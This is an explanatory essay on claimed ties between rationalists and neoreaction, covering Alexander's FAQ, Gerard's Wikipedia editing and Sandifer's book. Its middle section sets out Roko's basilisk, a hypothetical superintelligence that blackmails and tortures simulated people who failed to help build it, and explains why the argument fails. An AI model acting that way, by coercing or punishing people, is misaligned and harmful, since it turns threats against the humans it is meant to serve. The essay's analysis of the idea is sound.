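# Alleged links between the rationalist community and neoreaction

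## Neoreaction on rationalist blogs and Scott Alexander's Anti-Reactionary FAQ

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who try to reason better by studying cognitive bias and probability. It grew in the late 2000s out of Overcoming Bias, a blog where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, and the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, and it became the community's main meeting place.

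Neoreaction, or NRx, is an anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian movement that took shape on blogs in the same years. Its founding text is Unqualified Reservations, which the programmer Curtis Yarvin wrote under the pen name Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin held that the universities, the press and the civil service form an unelected ruling church, which he called the Cathedral, that stays in power whoever wins elections. He proposed running the state as a company. Elizabeth Sandifer, who wrote a critical book on the movement, described the scheme in Current Affairs' *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries* (2022). California would secede and install a chief executive with a monarch's powers, who would run it for profit. Yarvin suggested Steve Jobs for the role. Subjects would have no vote but could "exit" by moving to a rival state, and Yarvin imagined a patchwork of small city-states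 competing for residents and capital. The movement's other well-known theorist, the British philosopher Nick Land, named it the Dark Enlightenment and combined it with accelerationism, the view that capitalism and technology should advance without political restraint.

Since about 2010, critics have said that rationalists helped neoreactionary ideas spread. The accusation combines four claims: that the two groups shared readers, that rationalist sites gave neoreactionaries a hearing, that rationalism turned people into neoreactionaries, and that the two groups hold similar ideas. Evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the others.

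A few personal ties are undisputed. Moldbug commented at length on Overcoming Bias. Michael Anissimov worked at Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and later wrote for the neoreactionary blog More Right. Both facts appear in *Neoreactionary movement*, an article on RationalWiki, a left-leaning wiki that mocks pseudoscience and extremism and is critical of both groups. The article also says that for a long time LessWrong was the only place to encounter these ideas outside neoreactionary blogs, and that Yudkowsky explicitly repudiated neoreaction. These ties are good evidence that the two groups shared a social circle and that neoreactionaries got a hearing there, but weaker evidence that rationalism converted anyone to neoreaction. Moldbug started as a commenter on a right-wing blog, 2Blowhards,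 which published his first manifesto as a guest post, so rationalism can hardly have made him a neoreactionary. The order of Anissimov's career is consistent with conversion, but it doesn't show what changed his mind.

### The summary and the rebuttal

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had made his name on LessWrong, did more than any other rationalist to bring neoreaction to a wider readership, although he opposed it. In March 2013 he published "Reactionary Philosophy in an Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell" on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He wrote it as a steelman, the rationalist term for an opposing view restated in its strongest form. One of its arguments is that Western societies have moved left for centuries, from the divine right of kings to social democracy, and that they treat their critics unequally. A critic who wants faster movement to the left earns a reputation for boldness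 and perhaps a professorship, while one who wants to reverse any of it risks losing a job. On this view, much of what passes for dissent is agreement, and nobody will listen to the real dissenters.

Alexander meant the essay as a prelude to a refutation, but for seven months the only rebuttals were a few shorter posts. He published the refutation, *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (Alexander, 2013), on 20 October 2013. It is about 30,000 words long and is organised as numbered questions. Alexander chose Moldbug as a foil because he was the movement's most famous author, and Anissimov because he stated his theories plainly and gave evidence for them. Part 1 covers whether everything is getting worse and goes through Anissimov's indicators of decline, including suicide, debt, crime and happiness. Part 2 covers whether traditional monarchies are better places to live, Part 3 the nature of progress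 and the Cathedral, and Part 4 Moldbug's corporate state.

Neoreactionaries argued that an elected politician has to please voters and a dictator has to crush rivals, while a king whom nobody can challenge needs to do neither and is free to improve the country. Moldbug's example was Elizabeth I of England, who had no need to terrorise her subjects because only death could remove her. Alexander replied that a ruler whom rivals can remove only by killing has more to fear than a politician who can retire. Elizabeth's grandfather had won the crown in a civil war. Her half-sister Mary raised an army to take it from Lady Jane Grey, and then locked Elizabeth in the Tower of London. Alexander also noted that only about thirty of eighty-four Roman emperors died of even remotely natural causes.

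The FAQ next addresses mass murder by governments. Anissimov had written that kings very rarely, if ever, commit mass murder against their own people, and that "demotist" rulers are far worse. Moldbug defined demotism as rule in the name of the People, which covers Stalin, Hitler and every modern democracy. Alexander first objected to the category. He knew of no one defending Stalin, and he argued that grouping Britain with the Soviet Union merely lets Soviet deaths count against Britain. In the same way, he said, one could invent a word for grey animals with large ears, point to the size of elephants, and conclude that mice are bigger than grizzly bears.

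Alexander then gave death tolls for several monarchs. The French crown's crusade against the Albigensian heretics may have killed up to a million people when France had about twelve million. William the Conqueror's devastation of northern England in 1069–70 killed about 100,000, or roughly 5 per cent of the population, and the Chinese emperor Qin Shi Huang killed about a million of his twenty million subjects. King Leopold's personal rule over the Congo killed between two and fifteen million people. Alexander thought the Congo was an especially apt case because one man with overwhelming force ran it for profit, which is close to what Moldbug recommended. He hypothesized that absolute rulers have always killed more readily than liberal governments, and that the twentieth-century tyrants killed more people because they had better technology and larger populations.

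Alexander compared the stability of Habsburg Austria, which Anissimov admired, with that of Britain. Between 1800 and 1918, Napoleon conquered Austria twice, eleven simultaneous revolutions nearly destroyed it in 1848, it merged into a new dual state in 1867, and in 1914 it entered the world war that ended it. The United States, meanwhile, had transferred power forty-three times without a violent dispute over the succession. Alexander argued that elections promote stability because they settle who rules by a procedure everyone can check, give the discontented an easier option than raising an army, and keep the government popular enough that revolt has little point.

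Alexander picked the cases himself, and a handful of massacres over two thousand years is too few to establish a rate. He had to drop one of them, the Chinese warlord Zhang Xianzhong, after readers disputed that Zhang was any kind of reactionary. The count of forty-three peaceful successions depends on Alexander classifying the American Civil War, which followed Lincoln's election, as a regional secession. The storming of the US Capitol in January 2021, by a crowd that wanted to stop the certification of an election, also weakens his more confident statements. But Anissimov's claim was very strong, and a few counterexamples of this size are enough to refute it. Alexander's positive thesis, that elections are what keep democracies stable, is plausible but would need a much more systematic comparison than the FAQ contains.

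### Objections to the FAQ

Neoreactionaries had liked Alexander's Nutshell essay but disliked its sequel, the Anti-Reactionary FAQ. Nine days after the FAQ appeared, Isegoria's blog post of the same title, *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), carried a reply by the neoreactionary blogger Foseti. Foseti said that Alexander's earlier writing had described most reactionaries faithfully, but that no reactionary had claimed that everything is getting worse. According to Foseti, they claimed that huge improvements in technology hide a decline in almost everything else. Nick Land, posting as Outsideness, went further, arguing that the Cathedral spends the wealth that capitalism creates on ends that will finally destroy capitalism.

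Foseti is right that the FAQ overstates the case when it calls general decline a "staple" of reactionary thought. But in the passage Alexander quotes, Anissimov describes a society in "severe decline" and cites crime, suicide, debt and self-reported happiness as proof. Those are measurable, and Alexander measured them. The restated claim is harder to test. T. Greer, a commenter under the Isegoria post who described himself as open to reactionary thought, complained that it could not be falsified, since any good statistic could now be attributed to technology. When he asked what evidence would count against the theory, one reply was that political thought is not a scientific thesis and needs no such test. That argument rules out Anissimov's graphs as evidence for neoreaction as well as Alexander's as evidence against it.

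Another commenter, James James, made a better objection, which concerned crime. Alexander had compared murder rates because murder is hard to hide or redefine, and found between 1 and 2 per 100,000 people a year in Victorian England against 1.2 in modern Britain. But modern medicine saves many victims who would once have died. James cited a 2002 paper by the criminologist Anthony Harris and colleagues, who estimated that without such advances the United States would have had 50,000 to 115,000 homicides a year instead of 15,000 to 20,000. Alexander had anticipated this problem and pointed out that American aggravated assaults had more than halved in twenty years. That answers a claim about recent decades but doesn't rescue the Victorian comparison. If fewer of the wounded survived then, equal murder rates mean more serious violence now. The objection doesn't support monarchy, however, since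 Victorian Britain had a parliament.

In March 2014 Alexander added a note to the top of the FAQ saying that he no longer endorsed every statement in it, though he thought many of the conclusions were still correct. He wrote that Part 1 was weaker than it should have been, and that reactionaries had a reasonable complaint that he had treated them all as followers of Anissimov. He said the FAQ needed extensive revision, but he was prioritizing other projects.

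Alexander himself raised the possibility that the Nutshell, his summary of neoreaction, was better than his rebuttal. In the FAQ's opening answers, he worried that he had done "too good a job" for the other side. A hostile commenter at Isegoria agreed that the summary was better, and thought Alexander had taken more care with it because he was arguing against his own preconceptions. The Nutshell presents the strongest arguments Alexander could find or build, while the FAQ attacks what reactionaries actually said, including some claims he had left out of the summary because they struck him as dumb. The FAQ therefore leaves some of the Nutshell's arguments unanswered.

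### The cost of engaging

In 2014 a LessWrong user called Capla, who said he had discovered neoreaction through the site, opened a thread titled *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?* It drew 621 comments. One describes a "Circle of Life" that begins when somebody associates LessWrong with neoreactionaries, "even though there are like ten of them here total". People therefore come to LessWrong to discuss neoreaction, the visible discussion strengthens the association, and eventually the site's enemies announce that it is racist and neoreactionary. Alexander almost certainly wrote the comment. Its writer directs the discussion to Slate Star Codex and says he is already "way too tarnished by association with them to ever escape", and the next reply mentions sparing "Yvain", Alexander's name on LessWrong, the trouble of posting the link.

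Other comments suggest that neoreactionaries were a small faction that received a lot of attention, mostly from people outside it. One user had never heard of neoreaction anywhere but LessWrong and thought the site gave a false impression that it mattered. Another, Toggle, observed that posts beginning "I am not a neoreactionary, but..." seemed to outnumber posts by neoreactionaries, and promised to write no more than one comment a month on the subject. LessWrong's reader surveys also found few neoreactionaries.

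The circle does not refute the accusation, however. A commenter sympathetic to neoreaction argued in the same thread that its writers borrowed LessWrong's vocabulary because people who have learned there that the universe does not tend towards fairness, and to see institutions as optimising systems that can fail, are already close to rejecting democracy. This is a claim about similar ideas, and the commenter had an interest in making neoreaction and LessWrong look close. The argument is also flawed, because the same premises lead at least as easily to the FAQ's conclusion that elections are a clever device for preventing civil war.

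Users also disagreed about how to respond. One wanted the forum to ignore neoreaction, as it ignored creationism. Prismattic answered that others had already refuted creationism elsewhere, whereas neoreaction was new and somebody had to refute it. If outsiders were going to associate LessWrong with neoreaction anyway, Prismattic preferred that they think of the forum as a place where people criticised such ideas.

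In *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, a retrospective written ten years later, Alexander tentatively concludes that his rebuttal of neoreaction was not worth writing. He says that neoreaction's supporters concluded from his attention that he must like it and filled his comment section for years, and that its enemies drew the same conclusion and harassed him.

Alexander's critics do not accept that he was merely a bystander. The Miniver blog's *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024) calls him dangerously credulous about the far right. It quotes a 2019 Reddit comment in which he found talk of the Cathedral "tempting" because, although it flirted with conspiracy theory, it at least explained something real. He had been much harsher in the FAQ, where he pointed out that the leftward drift began long before Harvard or the New York Times had any influence, and that in the 1960s the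 Times, supposedly the Cathedral's mouthpiece, ran alarmed articles about the city's homosexuals. In the later comment he concedes some ground to one neoreactionary idea but does not endorse the movement. The same post quotes Sandifer, who charges that Alexander's blog became fertile ground for white nationalist recruitment and that a careless overview of him will send more people there.

### A stillborn movement and an influential founder

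In the retrospective, Alexander concludes more broadly that neoreaction was "stillborn", a few hundred people on the internet playing at monarchy. He gives several reasons. Neoreactionaries wanted competent elites to rule over a foolish public, but in 2016 the American right backed a populist. The alt-right, a looser and more populist far-right current, drew away the young readers who wanted edgy conservatism. More respectable movements took up the ideas he thought worth keeping. The wish for well-run new cities, for instance, went into the charter-city movement, which works through existing governments. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also undermined the image of the competent autocrat. He allows in passing that neoreaction "seduced some people" because they first met a few interesting ideas there and then accepted the rest, but he does not say where those people came from.

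This holds up well as an account of the organised movement but is much less convincing about Yarvin. In 2022 The Nation's *The Reactionary Prophet of Silicon Valley* already credited him with a quiet influence on the corporate and political far right. A newspaper column that ZNetwork reposted as *the dubious history of americas most famous monarchist* calls him a friend of Vice President JD Vance and an influence on many of the people who influence President Trump. Rosenberg (2026), in *Reactionary Bricolage*, gives his sway over powerful figures in the administration as a reason to study him. Such influence is hard to measure, and a friendship with Vance does not show that he changed any policy. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* suggests a more modest influence, in which Yarvin gave the technology industry's right wing few new ideas but gave it permission for what it already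 wanted, though even that is more influence than the word "stillborn" implies.

Alexander has since moved away from the view that these ideas went nowhere. In *Moldbug Sold Out*, from May 2025, he writes that Yarvin abandoned his principles "as soon as his ideas started getting close to power". He argues that the early Moldbug thought populist dictatorship would end in disaster and designed safeguards against it. The ruler must not owe his position to an election, a board of directors holding the cryptographic keys to the army's weapons must be able to dismiss him, and his state must be one of many, so that people and money can leave. Alexander lists sixteen conditions that Moldbug treated as vital in a few of the old posts, and finds that the Trump administration meets none of them.

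Some of the sixteen, such as the cryptographically locked weapons, are so peculiar that no government could be expected to pass, and the score is weak evidence of how far the administration shares Yarvin's broader preference for an unchecked executive. In *Curtis Yarvin’s Plot Against America*, a New Yorker profile, Ava Kofman saw echoes of his ideas in DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, but reported that he dismissed the whole effort as a "vibes coup".

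In *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin*, Zack Beauchamp (2026) accepts that Yarvin has influence, naming Vance, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, but denies that there is any thought behind it. Writing in November 2026, he examines Yarvin's post on that month's midterm elections, in which Yarvin claims that American parties are armies and that a Democratic victory in 2028 would probably bring a permanent one-party state. Beauchamp finds that Yarvin offers no evidence for either claim. This need not contradict Alexander, who was reading Yarvin's blog from fifteen years earlier and found definite proposals in it, however unworkable.

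Beauchamp's complaint that writers like Yarvin are parasitic on intellectual charity does bear on the Nutshell. He argues that a generous reader supplies the argument the author left out, and the author gets the credit. Alexander had admitted something close to this in 2013, when he wrote that the strong arguments in his summary were "not really the arguments Reactionaries believed or considered most important".

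## RationalWiki, David Gerard and Roko's basilisk

Critics who link the rationalists to neoreaction often bring up Roko's basilisk, an apolitical thought experiment about a future AI. A LessWrong user called Roko posted it in July 2010. It got its name a few months later from the legendary serpent that kills anyone who meets its eye, because if Roko's argument is right, reading the post puts the reader in danger.

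### The argument

Roko started from two of Yudkowsky's ideas. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, was a proposal for making a superintelligent AI safe by having it pursue what humanity would want on fuller reflection. Timeless decision theory was a theory of rational choice in which an agent should choose as if it were also deciding what every accurate copy or prediction of itself will do.

The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, he gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, the standard academic view, recommends defecting because it pays more whatever the other player does. But a player who faces an exact copy of himself knows that both will make the same choice, so he will get $10 if he cooperates and $1 if he defects.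 Timeless decision theory therefore recommends cooperating. The reasoning doesn't require the players to meet, or even to be alive at the same time.

Roko applied it to a benevolent AI. About 150,000 people die every day, and an AI that could save them would want to exist as early as possible. It cannot change the past, but people living before it can try to predict what it will do. If they expect it to punish everyone who knew about the dangers of advanced technology and gave less than all their spare income to reducing them, they may give more, so the AI has a reason to adopt that policy. Its targets might have died long before, so it would punish simulated copies of them. This would frighten only people who believe, as Yudkowsky did, that an accurate copy of you is you. People who had never thought about this would be safe, because a threat they could not foresee could not influence them.

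Roko also proposed an escape. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch of the universe, so a worried donor could buy a ticket, firmly commit any winnings to AI research, and treat the obligation as met.

### Why it fails

Once the AI exists, it gains nothing by punishing anyone. People have already given their money or kept it, and torturing copies of them would use up resources without changing that. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the argument on Reddit in 2014, but he pointed out that the objection depends on causal decision theory, which holds that only the physical effects of a choice matter. Someone who thinks that rational agents can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma has already rejected that principle and needs another reason to dismiss the basilisk.

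Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that blackmail benefits the blackmailer only if the victim gives in, so an AI that predicts people accurately has no reason to threaten someone who will ignore the threat. His rule was to accept trades that benefit both sides and ignore all blackmail, though he admitted that nobody had yet formally proved that a good decision theory leads to this rule.

The threat also requires each side to know a great deal about the other. A player can count on his copy because he knows exactly how it reasons, but no human knows exactly how a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet would reason. If people lack that knowledge, the AI does best by bluffing, letting them believe in the punishment but never carrying it out. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. This is probably the most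 useful objection for an anxious reader, because it holds whichever decision theory is correct.

RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* also applies an old objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. For any AI that would punish people who failed to help it, one can imagine another that would punish the people who did help, and there is no reason to think either is much more likely. Roko accepted this objection to his own argument in 2020.

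### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied angrily in the comments, telling Roko to "listen to me very closely, you idiot". He wrote, partly in capitals, that thinking in detail about a blackmailing superintelligence is the only thing that could give it a motive to carry out the threat. Within four hours he had deleted the post and its comments. He explained in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". Roko had mentioned in the post that one person at the Singularity Institute was having nightmares about the idea.

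Roko left the site and later wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas behind the post. The moderators removed further mentions of the argument for years. One user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers after each deletion, hoping to provoke harmful regulation that would make a global catastrophe slightly more likely. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and put up a page explaining the argument.

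In 2014 Yudkowsky said that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he had never thought that a CEV-based AI would torture anyone, but was shocked that someone would believe he had found an idea that could get its readers tortured and then promptly publish it. He also worried that some variant of the argument might work, and he saw no reason to leave the post up because he thought nobody could benefit from reading any variant.

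His words from 2010 mostly fit this explanation. He doubted even then that anyone, himself included, knew enough detail to be at risk. But he also said that he was removing the post to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail, and that coming up with a "genuinely dangerous thought" takes real cleverness. A reader who saw only that comment could reasonably conclude that LessWrong's founder took the danger seriously.

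### How the story spread

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it to protect people's sanity, and added: "Yes they really do believe that." RationalWiki's editors said they later gave the basilisk its own article because distressed LessWrong readers were emailing them for help with a subject that LessWrong refused to discuss.

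David Gerard, RationalWiki's system administrator and a volunteer administrator of Wikipedia since 2004, is the person most closely identified with that article. *Reliable Sources* (TracingWoodgrains, 2024), written by a critic, gives the fullest account of his role. Gerard joined LessWrong in October 2010 and wrote more than three thousand comments there, most of them civil. He predicted early on that the basilisk would be "in every history of the site forever". TracingWoodgrains reports that Gerard edited RationalWiki's article on it hundreds of times, starting in early 2013.

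The story reached a general readership in July 2014, when Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach claimed that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the premises, so for them the basilisk really was forbidden knowledge. Business Insider said the moral was to help the robots or be killed by them. The musician Grimes included a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 video, and she and Elon Musk got together in 2018 over the same pun.

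LessWrong users who have written about the affair say that RationalWiki, and the journalists who followed it, spread a false belief that the site's members accepted Roko's argument, with no evidence except the ban. RationalWiki's editors blame the ban for the belief's spread, because it drew attention to the idea and hid the replies to it. Both explanations can be true, and the LessWrong users largely accept RationalWiki's, conceding that the ban kept members from explaining what they thought. RationalWiki's editors acknowledge that the deleted comments contained extensive refutations. The two sides still disagree about how many members took the argument seriously.

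RationalWiki's claim has become much weaker over time. *Roko's basilisk* once said that LessWrong's members "really do believe" it. By March 2021 it said that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky considers the basilisk true, but that both accept "almost all of the premises" and that "some people", mainly on LessWrong, take it quite seriously. It also says that some people, without specifying how many, have suffered serious distress while being fairly sure that the idea is silly. Yudkowsky, however, rejects the most important premise, that a rational person would give in to the threat.

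The editors' only figures come from a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users on whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 142 (8.8 per cent) said yes, another 189 (11.8 per cent) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4 per cent) said no. The editors warn that respondents selected themselves, and conclude that there was "non-negligible ongoing concern". That seems fair, but the question covered any anxiety at any time, which falls far short of believing the argument.

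LessWrong users also complain that outsiders reversed Roko's point. RationalWiki presents the basilisk as a reason to accept certain ideas about AI or to fund them, whereas Roko was arguing against building an AI with CEV as its goal. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. The complaint is largely justified, and the 2021 article does mention that Roko wanted to expose a flaw in CEV. But the post also discussed giving more money to avoid punishment, and when asked whether he was following his own lottery plan, Roko answered "sure". So RationalWiki's reading has some basis in the text, although its critics say nobody has ever produced an example of someone using the argument to raise money.

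In 2025, the New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, who led a small breakaway group that LessWrong and rationalist meetups had banned, was preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota's blog described a fear of being tortured by unfriendly AIs for trying to save the world. This is nearly the opposite of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people for not trying hard enough, but it shows that ideas of this kind could preoccupy someone.

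### From the basilisk to neoreaction

RationalWiki also had an article on neoreaction, which Gerard began editing regularly in early 2014. Michael Anissimov appears in both articles. In 2013, after he had left the institute, he told fellow neoreactionaries that people were "foolish" not to take the basilisk seriously. Nick Land was also interested in the basilisk, though mostly as a satirist. He called Yudkowsky's angry reply "among the most gloriously gone texts of modern times", and his 2014 horror novella *Phyl-Undhu* features a technological cult resembling LessWrong and a character named Alex Scott. This is evidence that some neoreactionaries followed LessWrong closely, which nobody disputes.

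TracingWoodgrains interviewed Anissimov, who said that he started reading Yarvin around 2008 or 2009, hid his views from his colleagues at the institute, and spoke openly only after it let him go in 2012. He recalled that other rationalists were uninterested in his politics. This is one man's recollection, but by his account Yarvin's blog, rather than his rationalist friends, changed his mind.

RationalWiki's article *Neoreactionary movement* also argues that the two groups want similar things. It notes that Yudkowsky rejected neoreaction, but claims that his institute's goal "closely resembles" the neoreactionary one because both groups want a single sovereign, which for the institute is a friendly AI that rules for everyone's good. The resemblance is weak, because a single AI governing all of human space is nearly the reverse of Moldbug's patchwork of competing states. CEV also takes its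 aims from humanity as a whole, whereas neoreactionaries want a ruler who can disregard what the public wants.

Academic writers have also connected the basilisk to the far right. Writing in the journal Third Text in 2019, Ana Teixeira Pinto described it and Anissimov's blog More Right as related to a new form of fascist ideology, and in a 2021 thesis, Zoda reads it as neoreactionary myth-making. Elizabeth Sandifer took the title of her book on neoreaction from it. Roko's argument does not depend on any view about democracy, and he meant the punishment as a reason not to build such an AI, though neoreactionaries may well find a use for a story about an all-powerful ruler who punishes the disloyal.

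### The dispute on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors must cite published sources that the site considers reliable, and may not use their own research. They decide among themselves which outlets qualify. TracingWoodgrains accuses Gerard of using these rules against people he dislikes. Gerard had himself once warned, in an essay on Wikipedia policy that he worked on with his close friend Sandifer, that editors with an agenda could use the guideline on reliable sources "as a bludgeon". TracingWoodgrains also shows him judging outlets inconsistently. On RationalWiki he wrote of the Huffington Post that "the truth is not in them", but on Wikipedia he defended it as a perfectly normal news organisation.

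Gerard began editing Wikipedia's article on LessWrong two days after the Slate piece appeared. According to TracingWoodgrains, he spent the following years making the article tie the site more closely to the basilisk and neoreaction, and removing favourable material. In 2018, for example, he deleted news of the site's redesign because no reliable source had reported it. He added a survey in which fewer than 2 per cent of members called themselves neoreactionaries, later questioned its reliability, and removed it when he gave neoreaction its own section.

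The most serious charge concerns where that section's sources came from. By his own account, Gerard spent six months of 2015 and 2016 helping Sandifer research, edit and publicise her book, which thanked him and cited RationalWiki's article on the basilisk. Adam Riggio, whom TracingWoodgrains describes as a friend of a friend of Gerard's, then published an essay about the book, and Gerard cited the essay on Wikipedia as evidence of a link between LessWrong and neoreaction. If this is right, Gerard himself was largely the origin of the evidence he cited. TracingWoodgrains suspects that two other sources, in Breitbart and the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, also drew on Gerard's articles, but that is a guess. The German paper replied that its notes no longer existed.

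One source did not depend on Gerard. In 2013 TechCrunch reported that neoreactionaries occasionally turned up on LessWrong and similar forums, which TracingWoodgrains accepts as accurate. The circular citations therefore undermine Wikipedia's section as evidence, but they don't refute the modest claim that neoreactionaries got a hearing on LessWrong.

In 2020, while Scott Alexander was trying to stop the New York Times from printing his full name, Gerard repeatedly restored a reference in Alexander's Wikipedia article to an academic paper that Alexander had published under that name. After the Times report came out in February 2021, Gerard wrote that he had sent its reporter, Cade Metz, "SO MUCH material". Wikipedia discourages editors from writing about people with whom they are in a serious dispute, and several editors said that Gerard had a conflict of interest. He called the claim bizarre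 and demanded evidence from his edits. One supporter argued that a conflict would have to be two-sided, and another that sanctions should prevent harm rather than punish. Wugapodes, an administrator, answered that the conflict was obvious to anyone with eyes, and the editors voted to ban Gerard from editing about Alexander. Their decision is the best support for TracingWoodgrains's case because it came from Wikipedia editors rather than a rationalist blog.

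Gerard declined TracingWoodgrains's request for comment before publication, saying that he could not see it as a "productive use of my time". He had defended himself earlier, telling LessWrong users in 2017 that if the sources referred back to him, that only showed he was an expert on the subject. He had also argued on Wikipedia that an advocate of a fringe movement and a critic of it are not in equivalent positions. This second argument has some force in general, since Wikipedia does treat fringe ideas with extra suspicion. But it doesn't rebut the charge about Alexander, because the rule on personal disputes applies whichever side is right.

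TracingWoodgrains begins by saying that he is a "close onlooker" with strong opinions who had known much of the story for years. His claims about edits are the most reliable part of the essay, since Wikipedia keeps a public history of every change. He portrays Gerard as a disillusioned lover of the early internet who made LessWrong his scapegoat. This account of Gerard's motives is much more speculative, and several LessWrong readers who otherwise praised the essay said that he had not supported it. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that TracingWoodgrains understated the link with neoreaction, and pointed to an afterparty Yarvin had held around Manifest, a forecasting conference popular with rationalists.

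Wikipedia's article on LessWrong still covers neoreaction in late 2026. It now also mentions Yudkowsky's rejection of the movement and a 2016 survey in which 28 of 3,060 respondents identified as neoreactionaries.

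## Elizabeth Sandifer's Neoreaction a Basilisk and the replies to it

In April 2016 Elizabeth Sandifer, a former humanities academic best known for a long-running blog about Doctor Who, began posting excerpts from a book on Yudkowsky, Moldbug and Nick Land, and on 1 May she opened a Kickstarter campaign for it. Gerard (2016), who had edited the manuscript, reported on his blog that the campaign raised about $1,500 in twelve hours and $3,000 in eighteen. As the total rose, Sandifer promised backers more essays, including one on Donald Trump and one on Gamergate, an online campaign against feminists in gaming. On her site, Eruditorum Press, she set a goal of $12,000 for an essay on feminists who reject trans women, partly because she thought the book needed something that wasn't about white men.

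Backers had the title essay by that summer. The full book went on general sale in December 2017, and Eruditorum Press announced it as a collection of seven essays "about the alt-right and the end of the world". The other essays deal with the Austrian school of economics (in a piece written with Jack Graham), conspiracy theories about lizard people, and the investor Peter Thiel. Rationalists argued about the book mostly in May 2016, so they were arguing about the title essay, which fills roughly half of the finished volume.

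### The title essay

Sandifer starts from the premise "let us assume that we are fucked". She summarises the standard objections to each of her three subjects and adds some of her own, but she mainly reads them as horror writers. She argues that each man's own reasoning leads him to something he can't bear to face. The "basilisk" in the title refers to ideas of this kind and is taken from Roko's basilisk.

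Yudkowsky's basilisk is the original, Roko's basilisk, and Moldbug's is Marxism. Land fits this scheme less easily because he seeks out horror. Sandifer describes Land's lifelong subject as the violent destruction of the self, and his turn to neoreaction as the moment he found that end and declined to take it.

In an excerpt on Eruditorum Press, Sandifer says that the "fundamental connection" between the three men is a cyberpunk aesthetic, a taste for stories in which a clever person hacks a system or a mind. She does not claim that they share a political programme. Her example is Moldbug's essay "How Dawkins Got Pwned", which borrows Richard Dawkins's notion of memes, ideas that spread like genes, and tries to work out what a perfectly designed parasitic set of ideas would look like. Sandifer jokes that Moldbug ended up drawing plans for the Cathedral, the thing he was fighting. Her own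 method is similar, since she works inside a writer's system and uses its tools against him.

The essay wanders through Milton, William Blake and the television series *Hannibal* before concluding that empathy is a better response to a frightening future than control. owlectomy (2016), a Kickstarter backer who reviewed the essay that July, took from it that rationality needs empathy and imagination. Other sympathetic readers got lost, including one who reviewed *Neoreaction a Basilisk* on Goodreads in 2018 and wrote that after some thirty pages on Blake he could no longer tell what Sandifer was saying.

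Her reading of Yudkowsky depends on timeless decision theory, which Roko had used to build his argument. In a later excerpt on Eruditorum Press, she explains it through Newcomb's problem. A being that predicts people perfectly offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. Your choice can't change what is already in the box, yet people who take only the closed box get rich. Timeless decision theory recommends taking only the closed box.

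Sandifer argues that anyone who lives by this theory must look at themselves both from inside, as the person choosing, and from outside, as the predictor sees them. She compares this to the "dual consciousness" that the anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon found in Black people living under the gaze of white society. For the decision theorist it amounts to a "self-imposed panopticon", and she thinks this is why the theory leads to Roko's basilisk. She means the comparison partly as praise, because she is looking for a form of dual consciousness that somebody might want, and Yudkowsky's is the best she has found.

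This is a poor account of the decision theory. Sandifer says that Yudkowsky takes Newcomb's problem seriously because he hopes a future AI will resurrect him as a simulation, but the philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969, ten years before Yudkowsky was born, and philosophers have argued about it ever since. Evidential decision theory, which is older than timeless decision theory, also recommends taking one box. Timeless decision theory departs from the standard view only where somebody really is predicting or copying the agent, so the two agree about choosing shoes, one of Sandifer's examples. The image of a believer who feels constantly watched may still describe how the theory affected some anxious readers, which is closer to what a literary critic would want from it.

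### Marxism in Moldbug

In the first excerpt from *Neoreaction a Basilisk* published by Eruditorum Press, Sandifer writes that Marxism seems to "haunt the text" of Moldbug's blog. She says he asks many of Marx's questions and starts from many of the same observations, but then makes some huge generalisation or misses an obvious alternative. She compares him to Jupiter, a "failed star" with too little mass for nuclear fusion to begin, and credits the line to Jack Graham.

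Moldbug holds that the Cathedral decides which opinions are respectable, but he doesn't ask, as a Marxist would, who pays for its institutions and whose interests they serve. In her 2022 interview with Current Affairs, Sandifer pointed out that his list of the powers that control society omits finance. Land comes closer to a Marxist analysis, since he spent his academic career among Marxist theorists and wants to map exactly who buys political favours and what the favours are worth. But he too concludes that the Cathedral is in charge.

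As evidence, Sandifer counts 113 mentions of Marx in more than a million words of Moldbug's writing, including uses of "Marxism" as a general insult, and 469 mentions of Hitler. Moldbug never discusses Marx at length. In one of his last essays, he announces that "America is a communist country" and goes through several things this could mean, without naming Marx or considering whether Americans run their country on Marx's principles.

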